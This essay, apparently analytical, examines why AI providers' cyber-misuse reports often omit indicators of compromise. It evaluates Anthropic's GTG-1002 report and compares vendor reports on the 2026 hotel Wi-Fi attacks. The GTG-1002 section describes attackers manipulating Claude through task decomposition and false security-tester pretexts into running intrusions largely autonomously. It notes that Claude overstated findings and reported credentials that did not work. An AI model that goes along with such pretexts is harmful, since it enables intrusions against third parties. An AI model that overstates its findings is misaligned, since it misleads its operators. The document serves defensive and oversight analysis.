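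The uncertainty doesn't seem to have stopped companies that were already sharing threat information. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange it, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", although some newcomers may have held back. He thought the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but would benefit from an update, for instance to include distillation attacks, in which one company copies another's model by collecting its answers.

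### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to AI companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever they are based. It covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and its preamble mentions that IP addresses can identify people. In the Breyer case (2016), the EU's highest court held that even a changing IP address is personal data for a website operator that has legal means of identifying the user through the internet provider.

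Publishing an attacker's address can still be lawful. A company may process personal data for a legitimate interest if the affected person's rights don't outweigh it. The preamble recognises network security as such an interest, as long as the processing is "strictly necessary and proportionate", so a company has to weigh each case. It can easily justify publishing the address of a server that an attacker rented last month under a false name. Publishing the address of the bookkeeper's router is harder to justify because it leads to an innocent household. A company might reasonably give that address to the internet provider and leave it out of the public list. A hash of a malicious program normally doesn't identify anyone.

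An IP address has the same status under the GDPR whether it came from a prompt or a firewall log. European security companies publish attackers' addresses under the same rules, so the regulation can explain why a provider left out certain addresses, but not why a report has no indicators of any kind.

The GDPR also puts special limits on data about criminal offences, which makes describing a suspect riskier than printing a server address. Misuse reports sometimes describe the suspects and withhold the technical indicators, as Anthropic's did for the GTG-10007 hackers. The GDPR may not apply to those hackers, since they probably lived in China, but a general concern for privacy is unlikely to explain why a company would publish details of a student's career and withhold a file hash.

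### Victims, stolen records and stolen keys

Confidentiality is most justified for victims. A company that appears in a hacker's prompts may not have fixed the vulnerability yet, and naming it would invite other attackers. It may also have legal duties to notify customers and regulators in a certain order. These are good reasons to leave out the freight company's name, the address of its portal and the names of its internal machines, but they don't justify withholding details of the attacker's own server.

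Details such as an airline's size and the month of the attack can identify a victim even without a name. A provider that wants to protect the airline may have to give a vaguer date as well as omitting the name, which makes the report harder to compare with other reports.

If an agent printed stolen passwords or passenger data to the screen, the provider's transcript contains a copy, and publishing it would expose the data to more people. The provider can instead report the number and type of records. It can also remove the records and still publish the command that fetched them, if the command contains no names.

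Activity on a stolen API key is harder to disclose, because a mistake in separating the thief's requests from the key owner's would expose a customer's confidential work. The owner could agree to disclosure, and a subscriber's consent may well be enough under the Stored Communications Act, but a company that let its key leak has little reason to want publicity.

A provider could also publish the wrong address. If a thief worked from inside a victim's cloud systems, the connection addresses would belong to the victim, and a provider that listed them as "attacker egress addresses" would be telling other companies to block the victim. That is a reason to check addresses before publishing them, but it doesn't apply to hashes or to domains that the thief registered.

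### Police, courts and the victim's own lawyers

A police investigation can temporarily prevent a provider from saying anything about a case. Courts often seal warrants, and the FBI's warrant to xAI for a suspect's conversations with its Grok model was still sealed when Pfefferkorn wrote about it. A court can also forbid a company from telling a user that police have requested data. Even without an order, detectives may ask a provider not to name a server they are watching.

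Protecting an investigation is the strongest reason to withhold indicators when the servers are still in use, and it no longer applies once the investigation ends. The provider has usually banned the account before it publishes anything, so the attacker already knows that the provider noticed, but a published list would also reveal which servers the provider knows about. A provider could say that it was withholding indicators at the request of the police and release them later. If it does neither, readers have less reason to assume that an investigation is why the indicators are missing.

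Police working from the victim's side have trouble getting the provider's records. OpenAI's policy is to hand over user content only "in response to a valid warrant or equivalent", and it wants each demand to identify the account unambiguously. Detectives who had recovered inv.py from the freight company would have the script but no account name. OpenAI may be able to search for an account by the text of a prompt, since the Homeland Security warrant seems to have relied on that. But Pfefferkorn urges AI companies to resist such broad searches, because they can sweep in innocent people who typed something similar. That risk is small when the search is for 60 lines of unusual code, but would be much larger for a request like "a script to test passwords".

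The freight company itself would be even less likely to obtain the chats. Colorado Lawyer expects courts to refuse a civil subpoena (a demand for evidence in a private lawsuit) for their contents, because the Stored Communications Act has no exception for civil subpoenas. Litigants usually get around this by demanding the chats from the person who wrote them, but the company can't do that if it doesn't know who the intruder is.

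Courts have been more willing to order disclosure when OpenAI was the defendant. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that a federal judge rejected OpenAI's privacy objection and ordered it to give news publishers 20 million chat logs. One law firm's analysis in the National Law Review concludes that courts will expect companies to remove identities and use protective orders, which limit who may see the evidence, instead of withholding everything. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge told OpenAI to give a man's chats to the lawyers of a woman who said he was stalking her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

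Jones Day (2026) reports that another federal court, in a criminal case against a man named Heppner, found that users have no "substantial privacy interests" in conversations with a publicly accessible AI platform, in this case Claude. The court left room for a different answer on business systems with confidentiality terms, according to Insurance Business' *US court rules AI chat logs not protected by attorney-client privilege*. By contrast, The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) describes a New York state judge who quashed a subpoena because the chats were a litigant's preparation for a lawsuit.

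The rulings weaken the idea that chats are too private for anyone outside the company to see, but they don't amount to permission to publish. In the stalking case the logs went to one side's lawyers, and the newspaper case was about evidence for a trial.

### Protecting detection methods

AI providers don't want to teach attackers how to avoid detection. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic updated its classifiers after studying the 832 banned accounts and is developing signals for behaviour such as long attacks that run without human help. They don't say what triggers an alert. An attacker who knew could adjust a program until it stayed just below the threshold.

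It makes sense to withhold thresholds and the clues that connect one customer's accounts. If a provider wrote that it had linked 12 accounts through a shared payment card, the next attacker would use a different card for each account.

Publishing the address of a command-and-control server seems much less likely to give anything away. The attacker typed it into a prompt, and the misuse report already makes clear that the provider read the prompts. However, an attacker could give each account a different server address and then check the published list to see which accounts the provider had read. That would matter only if the provider was still watching some of them, so it could avoid the problem by banning them all before publishing the list.

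Security companies face the same trade-off on the victim's side and often publish anyway. Google released its detection rule for GRIDTIDE even though the attackers could learn from it exactly which byte sequences to change, presumably because defenders would gain more from it before the attackers made those changes.

Protecting detection methods is an even weaker reason for leaving out totals. A hacker who learns that a provider banned 900 accounts in six months learns almost nothing about how to avoid a ban.

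### How incident-response firms protect their clients

The companies that investigate break-ins owe their clients at least as much secrecy as AI providers owe their customers. A contract usually forbids them to reveal even that the client called them in. Often the client's lawyers hire the investigators, so that the report can count as legal advice and stay out of later lawsuits. Courts don't always accept this. In 2020 an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report on its data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons.

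This privilege protects what a client and its advisers tell each other, but not the underlying facts, such as the address of an attacker's server. Investigators can therefore leave the report with the lawyers and, if the client agrees, publish a list of addresses and hashes. Google published 26 addresses that UNC2814 had used but did not name the 53 organisations the group had broken into.

Preparing such a list takes considerable work. Raw evidence is full of the client's internal addresses and machine names, and Vasan and colleagues describe how analysts remove these, along with personal details, before sharing anything outside the organization. Of the 18 practitioners they surveyed, 17 named the risk of exposing sensitive information as a difficulty, more than named any other problem.

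Vasan and colleagues cite a measurement in which 67% of security vendors analysed threats but only 17% shared their findings. A lot of incident response ends in a confidential document that outsiders never read, so it would be unfair to compare an AI provider's thinnest report with the security industry's best work. Still, readers expect a published report on a campaign to include indicators, and client confidentiality has not prevented investigators from including them.

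### Whether the same separation works for prompts

The case for separating indicators from prompts is that an address is the same wherever it was found. If the attacker had pasted 198.51.100.200 into the chat, the provider could publish that address and keep the rest of the conversation private. Other customers would lose nothing, and the attacker, who broke the terms of service, has no good claim to protection. Anthropic's September 2026 report printed lists of indicators in several cases, so at least one American provider believes it can do so lawfully.

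The best argument against publishing network indicators is that the provider may not know whose they are. An investigator working for the victim has a list of the client's machines and can watch one of them connect to an unfamiliar server and send out six gigabytes. The provider sees only an address in a conversation, which might belong to the attacker, a victim, a practice lab or a stranger. The explanation of whose it is comes from the attacker, who has already described the attack as an "authorised test".

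Telling the attacker's infrastructure from the victim's is difficult even with better evidence. Vasan and colleagues planted an invented victim's identity in published reports on five real campaigns and asked three language models to remove it. The models found nearly every planted identifier when the instructions put privacy first. But they repeatedly had trouble telling the two kinds of infrastructure apart, which a provider would need to do.

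Even a provider that is usually right would list some addresses by mistake. Suppose it extracts 500 addresses from banned accounts and judges 98% of them correctly (these numbers are invented). Ten addresses on its list would then belong to victims or bystanders, and companies around the world might block them.

Some banned customers may also be innocent. Security testers are paid to break into their clients' networks, and their prompts resemble an attacker's. A provider can restore an account it banned by mistake, but if it has also listed the tester's servers as criminal in a published report, other companies will have copied the list and may never receive the correction. Incident-response firms run much less of this risk because their work starts with a client who says the intrusion was unauthorized.

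These objections are good reasons to choose indicators carefully, but they don't justify publishing none. A provider often has more than a mention of an address, especially when an agent did the work. If a command's output shows a victim's machine connecting to 198.51.100.200 and receiving instructions, the provider has fairly strong evidence of what that server is for. It can publish that address, leave out another that came up once in a chat, and say how sure it is of each one it publishes.

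| Item in the provider's records | Best reason to withhold it | Inability or choice |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from a zero-retention customer | The provider did not store them | Inability |
| Server address under a court's secrecy order | The order | Inability, until the order ends |
| Server address that command output confirms | The Stored Communications Act, if it applies and no exception fits | Mostly choice |
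| Server address that came up once in a chat | It may belong to a bystander | Choice, and a sound one |
| Full text of a malicious script | Other criminals could use it | Choice; a hash or a few distinctive lines would avoid the problem |
| The victim's name and machine names | Harm to the victim | Choice, unless a contract or law forbids it |
| Rule that flagged the account | Attackers would evade it | Choice, and a sound one |
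| Number of accounts banned for hacking | None of the reasons above | Choice |

The risk of misuse justifies leaving the full script out of a report, but not leaving out every line. Printing all 60 lines of inv.py would give anyone a working tool. A hash would be harmless, but it wouldn't match the attacker's edited copy. Two or three odd lines, such as a misspelled error message, would let the freight company search its disks and would be of no use to a thief.

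## Judging a report without indicators: the GTG-1002 case

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic published a 13-page report on a group it calls GTG-1002. The report included no hashes, addresses, domains or code from the attackers. The company had high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. It said that in September the group had used Claude Code against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, had broken into a handful of them, and had left 80 to 90% of the tactical work to the model. Anthropic believes this was the first documented cyberattack to run at scale largely without human intervention. Many people wanted to check that claim but had very little evidence to work with.

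### What Anthropic described

The attackers built a program that split each attack into small technical tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude and kept track of the results. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude used hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software.

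| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choice of target | Very little | Entered the target and persuaded Claude to take part |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Listed systems and possible weak points, for several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| 3. Finding a flaw | Wrote and tested an exploit | Approved its use |
| 4. Credentials and movement | Collected credentials, tried them on other systems, mapped the network | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to sensitive systems |
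| 5. Data collection | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| 6. Documentation | Kept records of services, credentials and stolen data | Apparently passed the access on to other teams |

In a shorter summary on its website, Anthropic put the number of critical human decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign.

The report gives rough times for two jobs. In one, Claude found a flaw, wrote an exploit and got into the network in one to four hours, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. Claude's share of the time on either job would be between 86% and 99%.

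Those times don't include building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built it and that this was the hardest part of the system.

Anthropic was frank about Claude's mistakes. The model reported credentials that didn't work and sometimes presented publicly available information as a critical discovery, so the operators had to check everything it claimed.

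### What the report left out

Anthropic didn't name the victims or their countries. It didn't say how many accounts it had banned or exactly how many intrusions had succeeded. It described the tools only by type, such as network scanners, password crackers and programs for attacking databases. It gave no grounds for attributing the campaign to the Chinese state.

Some of the steps in the report would have left traces that other companies could search for. In one step, Claude exploited a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests of the outsider's choosing. Claude confirmed that the exploit worked through "callback responses".

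1. The attacker sends the server a request containing the address of a machine that the attacker controls.
2. If the flaw is real, the server connects to that address.
3. The attacker's machine records the connection, which confirms the flaw.

The target's firewall or DNS log would then contain the callback address. If the attackers used their own domain, any company could have searched its logs for it, but a match would have meant much less if they used one of the free callback services that security testers share. Claude also wrote a custom exploit and created a backdoor user account, so a victim might have found a distinctive request in its web log and an unfamiliar account name.

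### How far an outsider could test it

| Part of the claim | What Anthropic published | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions happened | Sectors, about 30 targets, a "handful" of successes | Nothing, although a victim that Anthropic had notified could check its own logs |
| A Chinese state group did it | A confidence level | Nothing at first; a little after later statements |
| The group used Claude | A detailed description of the tasks | Whether the description is technically plausible |
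| Claude did 80 to 90% of the work unaided | Percentages, rough times, request rates | Whether the figures agree with one another |

Anthropic later explained part of its attribution. Klein told CyberScoop that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups and that the targets suited China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein added that Anthropic had other evidence it could not disclose.

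On 17 December 2025, Logan Graham, who runs Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, gave similar grounds in testimony to two House subcommittees. The hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), adds that the operators took lunch breaks. Graham also cited technical evidence from the network the group had used to disguise its access to Claude.

That network is potentially the best evidence, because one of its addresses might already be listed in a government advisory on Chinese hackers. Anthropic hasn't published the addresses, so readers can't check. Office hours are much weaker evidence, because several countries share China's time zone and a careful impostor can keep Chinese hours.

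The holiday doesn't quite fit the calendar. According to Graham, Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, which puts that activity in September or the last days of August. The company then banned accounts over about ten days. But China had no public holiday in 2025 between early June and 1 October. Perhaps the operators had been using their accounts since the spring to build the framework, or perhaps they took 3 September off, when Beijing held a parade for the 80th anniversary of the end of the Second World War. Anthropic hasn't given the date of the holiday, so the mismatch remains unexplained but doesn't refute the claim.

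The 80 to 90% figure has a different problem. Anthropic has described it as a share of "tactical work" in the report, of the campaign in the web summary, and of the campaign's tasks in Graham's written testimony. The testimony also gives a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator, which by headcount would be ten out of eleven, or 91%. These descriptions may all be reasonable, but they measure different things, and Anthropic published no list of tasks from which a reader could calculate any of them.

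The web summary originally said that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second". The next day Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. A reader could have caught the mistake by comparing the summary with the full report, which gave the lower rate, but nobody outside the company could have caught it if both had contained it. The wrong figure had already spread before the correction. Mike Bell of the security company Suzu Labs quoted it in an SC Media commentary, *Anthropic's AI disclosure*, and wondered how the attackers had paid for so much computing.

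### The criticism

The most repeated complaint came from Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, who wrote on LinkedIn that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." Beaumont added that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that defenders could already detect them. In another post, quoted in BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), Beaumont suspected that Anthropic had left out indicators because it didn't "want to be called out". Daniel Card, another researcher, called the report "marketing guff" and said that AI was a "super boost" but not Skynet. BleepingComputer asked for technical information about the attacks and got no answer.

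The Stack collected similar criticism. A consultant who posts as Kostas T complained that Anthropic "didn't give defenders a single IOC" (indicator of compromise) and called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". An offensive security specialist known as djnn thought it "smells like bullshit" and listed what such reports usually contain: domains, file hashes, phishing addresses with dates, the attackers' tools and a mapping to MITRE ATT&CK. The security blog mbgsec (2025) also wanted code snippets and network captures, but said a capable hacker could still use the report as a blueprint.

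The comparison with normal practice is fair. Murray pointed to an advisory on Chinese state espionage that America's CISA had recently issued with agencies from other countries, which included indicators. The Stack made the same point with Volexity's October report on UTA0388, the phishing group whose members also used ChatGPT. Volexity had published indicators and explained that it thought the hackers used language models because they made nonsensical decisions, worked at a high tempo and ran many kinds of campaigns. It cautioned that no single clue could prove this.

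The complaint about ordinary tools differs from the others because it would hold even if everything in the report were true. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) compared Claude's role to that of Metasploit, a hacking toolkit that has existed for decades, and questioned the value of the automation if so few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic acknowledged that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source software and wrote that the novelty lay in how the framework combined it. Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. The two sides mostly disagree about how much the combination matters.

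Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can". His suspicion was reasonable in 2025 but is harder to defend now. Even then, heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* noted that a package called Hexstrike let AI agents operate more than 150 security tools, although it still needed a lot of human help. Later cases, such as the theft of thousands of credentials by AI agents in 2026, make it more believable that Claude could do what Anthropic described, but they don't show that it did so for this group in September 2025.

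Others questioned the motives of the hackers or of Anthropic. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model, and wondered whether they wanted publicity. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does have an interest in the story, which Graham used before Congress to argue for government testing of models and limits on China's access to advanced chips. But the report also describes how easily the operators fooled Claude and how often it made things up. A company inventing a story to impress customers would be less likely to include such embarrassing details.

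The most useful criticism came from Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, who gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks. She asked which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to step in and how reliable the output was, and she requested prompts, code samples and examples of failures. A list of network addresses would not provide any of this information.

### The replies

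Anthropic has responded that it shared the evidence privately. Klein told CyberScoop that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others it had information-sharing agreements with, but that this was "not something that we wanted to share with the general public". That sounds as if Anthropic chose not to publish the indicators, rather than being legally prevented from doing so. Graham testified that the recipients included other leading AI labs. Anthropic also says it notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities.

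If so, Beaumont's suspicion that Anthropic feared exposure is somewhat less plausible, since a company without real evidence would be unlikely to send fake evidence to competitors who could recognise it. But outsiders don't know what the recipients got or whether any of them found a match.

Other replies come from a discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, where KaiserPro also commented. One user, EMM_386, argued that Anthropic isn't a security company and was warning the industry about a new kind of attack, not helping defenders find one campaign. "What would the IoCs even be?" this user asked. Another user thought that an AI hacker does what a human hacker does, only faster, and so leaves nothing special behind.

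This is partly true, since the hash of a common tool doesn't identify who used it. But even an attacker who uses only common tools has to connect from somewhere, and this group also used callbacks. Graham testified that Anthropic "collected the technical indicators of these attacks", so there were indicators to list.

Another defence of withholding the indicators is that state hackers replace their servers so quickly that a published list would soon be stale. This argument appears in AI Paper Delta's *Anthropic’s paper smells like bullshit*, an anonymous digest of the Hacker News discussion. The digest is a poor source, and also refers to an indicator disclosure that Anthropic never made. Neither the report nor Graham's opening testimony uses the argument. If the servers did change that quickly, blocking the addresses in November would probably have achieved little, but that doesn't justify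 withholding them altogether, because stale addresses still help companies search old logs, and some groups, such as UNC2814, seem to keep their servers for years.

### MITRE's catalogue entry

MITRE ATT&CK now has an entry for the campaign, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* (C0062), which attributes it to "a likely China nexus espionage actor" and lists 26 techniques, from scanning to database theft. A reader might well take this official-looking entry for an independent assessment.

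MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* cites only Anthropic's own publications, and nothing in it comes from a victim, a government or a security company's investigation. In the entry's data file, every described technique cites a single source, Anthropic's November 2025 report. The summary at the top of the entry cites that report and Anthropic's web summary. Glexia's copy of the entry, *C0062*, gives both references in full and shows that MITRE retrieved them on 20 April 2026.

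MITRE's analysts had to interpret Anthropic's report, and in places they went beyond it. They filed the group's penetration-testing machines under "Compromise Infrastructure", the category for other people's servers that attackers hijack. Anthropic had said only that the machines were dedicated to penetration testing, so the attackers may have rented or owned them. The analysts also recorded stolen data as leaving "over Claude", but in Anthropic's database example Claude downloads the results to a "local system". A defender who read MITRE's entries before Anthropic's report could easily mistake these interpretations for observations.

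Anthropic's June 2026 study of banned accounts credits the group with 30 techniques, while MITRE counted 26. The difference may not mean much, since Anthropic's researchers worked from its account records and MITRE's from a published narrative. The study also attributes the group's maximum risk score to the framework around the model. These details add to the original report but come from the same source, Anthropic.

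### Whether anyone has confirmed it

As of early December 2026, more than a year after the report, no victim, government or security company appears to have published its own evidence of the campaign. The public has received only further statements from Anthropic. Bell had expected the "coming days and weeks" after the report to provide more clarity, and listed what might help: indicators, statements from affected organisations, a government's view of the attribution and analysis by outside researchers.

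On 3 December 2026, Malpedia's entry for Anthropic's report listed two related articles, both by Anthropic. One is the company's September 2026 report. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, observed that this report does include "indicators of compromise (IOCs) that can be used by security teams". Malpedia does not list GTG-1002 among the groups for the September report.

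Many people have repeated the claim, but repetition doesn't confirm it. The House Committee on Homeland Security's (2025) letter asking Anthropic to testify recounted the campaign "according to Anthropic's November 2025 report". Graham then described the campaign under oath, which makes lying riskier but doesn't add a second record. Royal Hansen of Google, who testified after Graham, discussed AI-enabled malware that Google had found but didn't mention GTG-1002 in his oral statement.

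Details also change as people repeat them. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the training organisation SANS, Lee calls the campaign "something that actually happened" and refers to about 30 "US targets". Graham testified in writing that the targets belonged to foreign governments and global companies. CyberScoop's article opens by saying that Anthropic claimed a breach of at least 30 organisations, but the company had claimed about 30 attempts and a handful of successes. Readers could correct such errors themselves if they had a list of victims, or even of countries.

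### Why untested doesn't mean false

If Anthropic had published a callback domain, companies that had never dealt with Anthropic could have searched their September logs for it. A match would have supported the report, and many empty searches would have counted against it. Anthropic published nothing to search for, so neither result was possible. This is a good reason to give the report less weight than one that has survived such a search, but it isn't evidence that the attacks never took place.

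The odds calculation for indicators also applies here, using invented numbers. AI providers often omit indicators even when they describe real hackers, as OpenAI did in October 2025, so suppose that 70% of their true reports lack indicators, compared with 95% of their false ones. If a reader initially thinks there is an 80% chance that the intrusions happened, or odds of 4 to 1, the omission lowers the odds to about 2.9 to 1, or a chance of about 75%.

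No victim has spoken up, but this lowers the chance only a little further, because attacked organisations seldom disclose attacks voluntarily. If there were five victims and each had a 5% chance of speaking up within a year, all five would stay silent 77% of the time, compared with certain silence if there were no victims. This difference brings the chance down to about 70%.

Suppose Anthropic had published the domain, and an unconnected company had a 50% chance of finding it in its logs if the report were true and a 0.5% chance if it were false. A match would have raised the probability that the report was true from the same initial 80% to 99.8%, and no match would have lowered it to 67%. The reader would have learned far more from a match than from the omission or the silence.

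None of this bears on the figure of 80 to 90%, which could be badly wrong even if every intrusion was real.

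## Comparing two reports on one campaign: the hotel Wi-Fi attacks of 2026

Readers can compare two reports on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks of 2026. An investigator on the victims' side published indicators, and an AI provider described what appear to be the same hackers from its account telemetry. No such comparison is possible for GTG-1002, because nobody outside Anthropic has published evidence on it.

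A third company, the security firm ReliaQuest, was the first to report the campaign. Its *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi* (Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues, 2026), published on 23 July 2026, described hijacked Wi-Fi at hotels and conference centres. Eight days later, Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) gave the campaign its name and attributed it to hackers Microsoft calls Storm-2945. Microsoft considers them part of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

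Anthropic's report came out on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The report's case study of GTG-20006, the Russian espionage operation whose AI agents rebuilt detected malware, includes a paragraph on hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic says Microsoft had already described the method as CaptiveCrunch.

### How the attack worked

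A hotel guest usually has to sign in to the Wi-Fi on a web page called a captive portal. The gateway that serves this page also handles the guest's DNS queries, so attackers who control it can choose the answers.

1. The guest's laptop joins the network and asks for the address of a familiar site, such as microsoft.com.
2. The gateway replies with the address of a server that the attackers control.
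3. The laptop connects to that server, which shows a page of the attackers' choice.

Some guests saw a fake Microsoft sign-in page. Others saw a page that told them to enter a code on Microsoft's real sign-in page. Entering the code signed the attackers in to the guest's account, a technique called device code phishing. Others saw a fake update that installed malware.

Because all this happens in the hotel, the firewall log at the guest's employer may contain no trace of it. The employer has to search the laptop's records and its own Microsoft 365 sign-in log. Capraro and colleagues recommend a VPN that carries all of a laptop's traffic, including DNS queries, to the company's network before the hotel's gateway can interfere. A company that already used such a VPN may find nothing even if its staff stayed at a hotel with a hijacked gateway.

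### The reports side by side

| | Capraro and colleagues (ReliaQuest) | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 23 July 2026 | 31 July 2026 | 10 September 2026 |
| Activity | Since at least June | Hotel networks since early May; related phishing since February | No dates for the hotel attacks |
| Targets | Travelling employees in finance, law, health care, energy and other industries | Travellers in several countries | Guests linked to Ukraine, including officials and drone makers |
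| Entry route | Probably exposed administration pages and weak passwords (low-to-medium confidence) | Still under investigation | Compromised administrator credentials; at least three Wi-Fi vendors |
| Malware | None reported | CornFlake, ChocoShell | PowerChrome, WUEngine, Shadow C2, MiniPlasma, CloudSyncSvc; two phone tools |
| Infrastructure | Four domains, three IP addresses, one email address | Four domains, six IP addresses | Indicator table not compared here |
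| Actor | Methods similar to APT28's; no attribution | Storm-2945, part of Midnight Blizzard | GTG-20006, consistent with Midnight Blizzard |
| Evidence of AI use | None reported | Comments in a script; a general statement | Observed use of Claude |

The starting dates conflict less than they seem to, because "at least June" and "early May" refer to the earliest activity each company noticed. The attackers may have begun before either date.

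### Twelve indicators

Microsoft's original table has four domains, six IP addresses and two file hashes, each with the date it was first seen. Seven of the 12 are also in ReliaQuest's list.

| Indicator | Microsoft's description, simplified | First seen | In ReliaQuest's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107.189.26[.]194 | ChocoShell command server and DNS server for the hotel attacks | 27 February | No |
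| 104.194.159[.]150 | Interception server | 28 April | Yes |
| ms365-live[.]com | Leads to device code phishing | 14 May | Yes |
| 38.146.28[.]75 | Interception server | 1 July | Yes |
| 213.145.86[.]112 | ChocoShell command server | 1 July | No |
| Hash beginning 918fa52a | CornFlake | 3 July | No |
| Hash beginning be998574 | ChocoShell | 10 July | No |
| 38.146.28[.]132 | DNS server for the hotel attacks | 15 July | No |
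| 31.57.243[.]154 | Interception server | 16 July | Yes |
| owa-ms365[.]com | Interception site | 16 July | Yes |
| m365-owa[.]com | Interception site | 20 July | Yes |
| ms365-device[.]com | Leads to device code phishing | 23 July | Yes |

The gaps in the last column make sense. Four of the five missing items belong to the malware, and ReliaQuest reported no malware.

The first row is probably the most important because it connects the malware to the hotel attacks. According to Microsoft, ChocoShell received commands from 107.189.26[.]194, and the same machine answered DNS queries for the hotel attacks. Only Microsoft has published this connection. Without it, a sceptic could argue that one group hijacked the hotels and another wrote the malware.

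Microsoft doesn't define "first seen". It could mean the first connection in Microsoft's records or the day someone registered the domain. The "first seen" date for ms365-live[.]com is 14 May, but Microsoft saw hotel pages lead to device code phishing only from 16 July. A connection to that domain in June is therefore suspicious, but it doesn't show which trick the guest saw.

ReliaQuest includes one item that Microsoft's table lacks, the Gmail address used to register the domains. This could be very useful to an AI provider. Anthropic says GTG-20006 used AI workflows to register domains for its phishing emails, so Anthropic's logs may contain registration details. If the Gmail address or one of the four domains appeared in a Claude session from before 23 July, that would almost certainly tie the account to the hotel attacks.

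Anthropic's case study also has a heading for indicators of compromise, but its table could not be read for this comparison, so it is unknown here whether the table shares any items with Microsoft's. Readers who have Anthropic's PDF can check it for the 12 items above. Anthropic published 41 days after Microsoft and had read its report, so it could have copied an address from there. A match would count as new evidence only if Anthropic said the item came from the attackers' sessions.

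The lack of a match would be only weak evidence against a link between the two reports, because the group used disposable servers and rebuilt its malware so often that the two companies could easily hold different versions of the same program.

Microsoft also modified its page, on 5 October. The table had been the same on 1 August and 8 September. We do not know what changed in October, and this comparison uses the earlier table. Anyone who cites the indicators should note the date of the copy they used, and preferably save it.

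### A query that cannot find what it looks for

Microsoft also published searches that users of its security products can run. One is meant to find ChocoShell's messages to its command server, which resemble requests for a tracking pixel, the tiny image that many websites use to count visitors. As published, this search almost certainly returns nothing, even on an infected network.

In the address https://example.com/t/pixel.gif?m=1, the domain is example.com and everything after it is the path and its parameters. The query searches the log's domain field for an exact match to "/t/pixel.gif?m=", but no domain name contains a slash. Even if a badly configured product wrote the path into that field, real messages wouldn't match because they have a status after the equals sign.

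The obvious fix is to search for the text anywhere in the full web address field, which the query already prints in its results. Because ChocoShell's traffic is encrypted, this search would work only on logs from a system that sees the full address, such as a proxy that decrypts traffic. It might also return legitimate websites that happen to use the same path.

Other queries on the page find ChocoShell's traffic by the known server, 213.145.86[.]112. The faulty query is the only search for ChocoShell's messages that doesn't depend on that server, so defenders would need it after the attackers moved to another one. It returns an empty result, which a defender could mistake for evidence that ChocoShell isn't on the network.

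Another query puts the two file hashes in curly quotation marks, which Microsoft's query language doesn't accept. This mistake is less harmful because the defender gets an error message and can fix it. Several queries also search only the last 30 days. Someone who first heard of the campaign from Anthropic on 10 September and ran them that day would have searched back only to 11 August, which is later than every first-seen date in the table.

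Analysts can check the query by running it on a test log that contains one invented record with the suspicious path. If the query misses that record, an empty result on real logs does not show that the path is absent from them.

### CloudSyncSvc and "Cloud Sync Service"

Microsoft and Anthropic have no malware name in common, which is normal because security companies often invent their own names. Some of Anthropic's may also come from the attackers' files or prompts. But a Windows program that Anthropic lists as CloudSyncSvc looks related to CornFlake. According to Microsoft, CornFlake installs itself as a service, a program that Windows runs in the background, with the display name "Cloud Sync Service". Programmers commonly shorten "service" to "svc".

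The match isn't exact. A Windows service has both a short internal name and a display name, and CornFlake's short name is svchost32, after a genuine part of Windows. CloudSyncSvc looks like a short name. Another version of CornFlake may have used it, which would be unsurprising given how often its makers revised the malware. It could also be the attackers' name for the project, or the name of a different program.

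The name is better evidence of a shared operator than of a shared program. Microsoft also found the web page from which the attackers controlled infected machines, which it calls FruitStone. The attackers had labelled the page "CloudSync Console" and given it the footer of an apparently invented software company. If they used one cover story for two tools, they could have used it for a third. Many legitimate programs also use the phrase "cloud sync", so malware with that name is less likely to be noticed.

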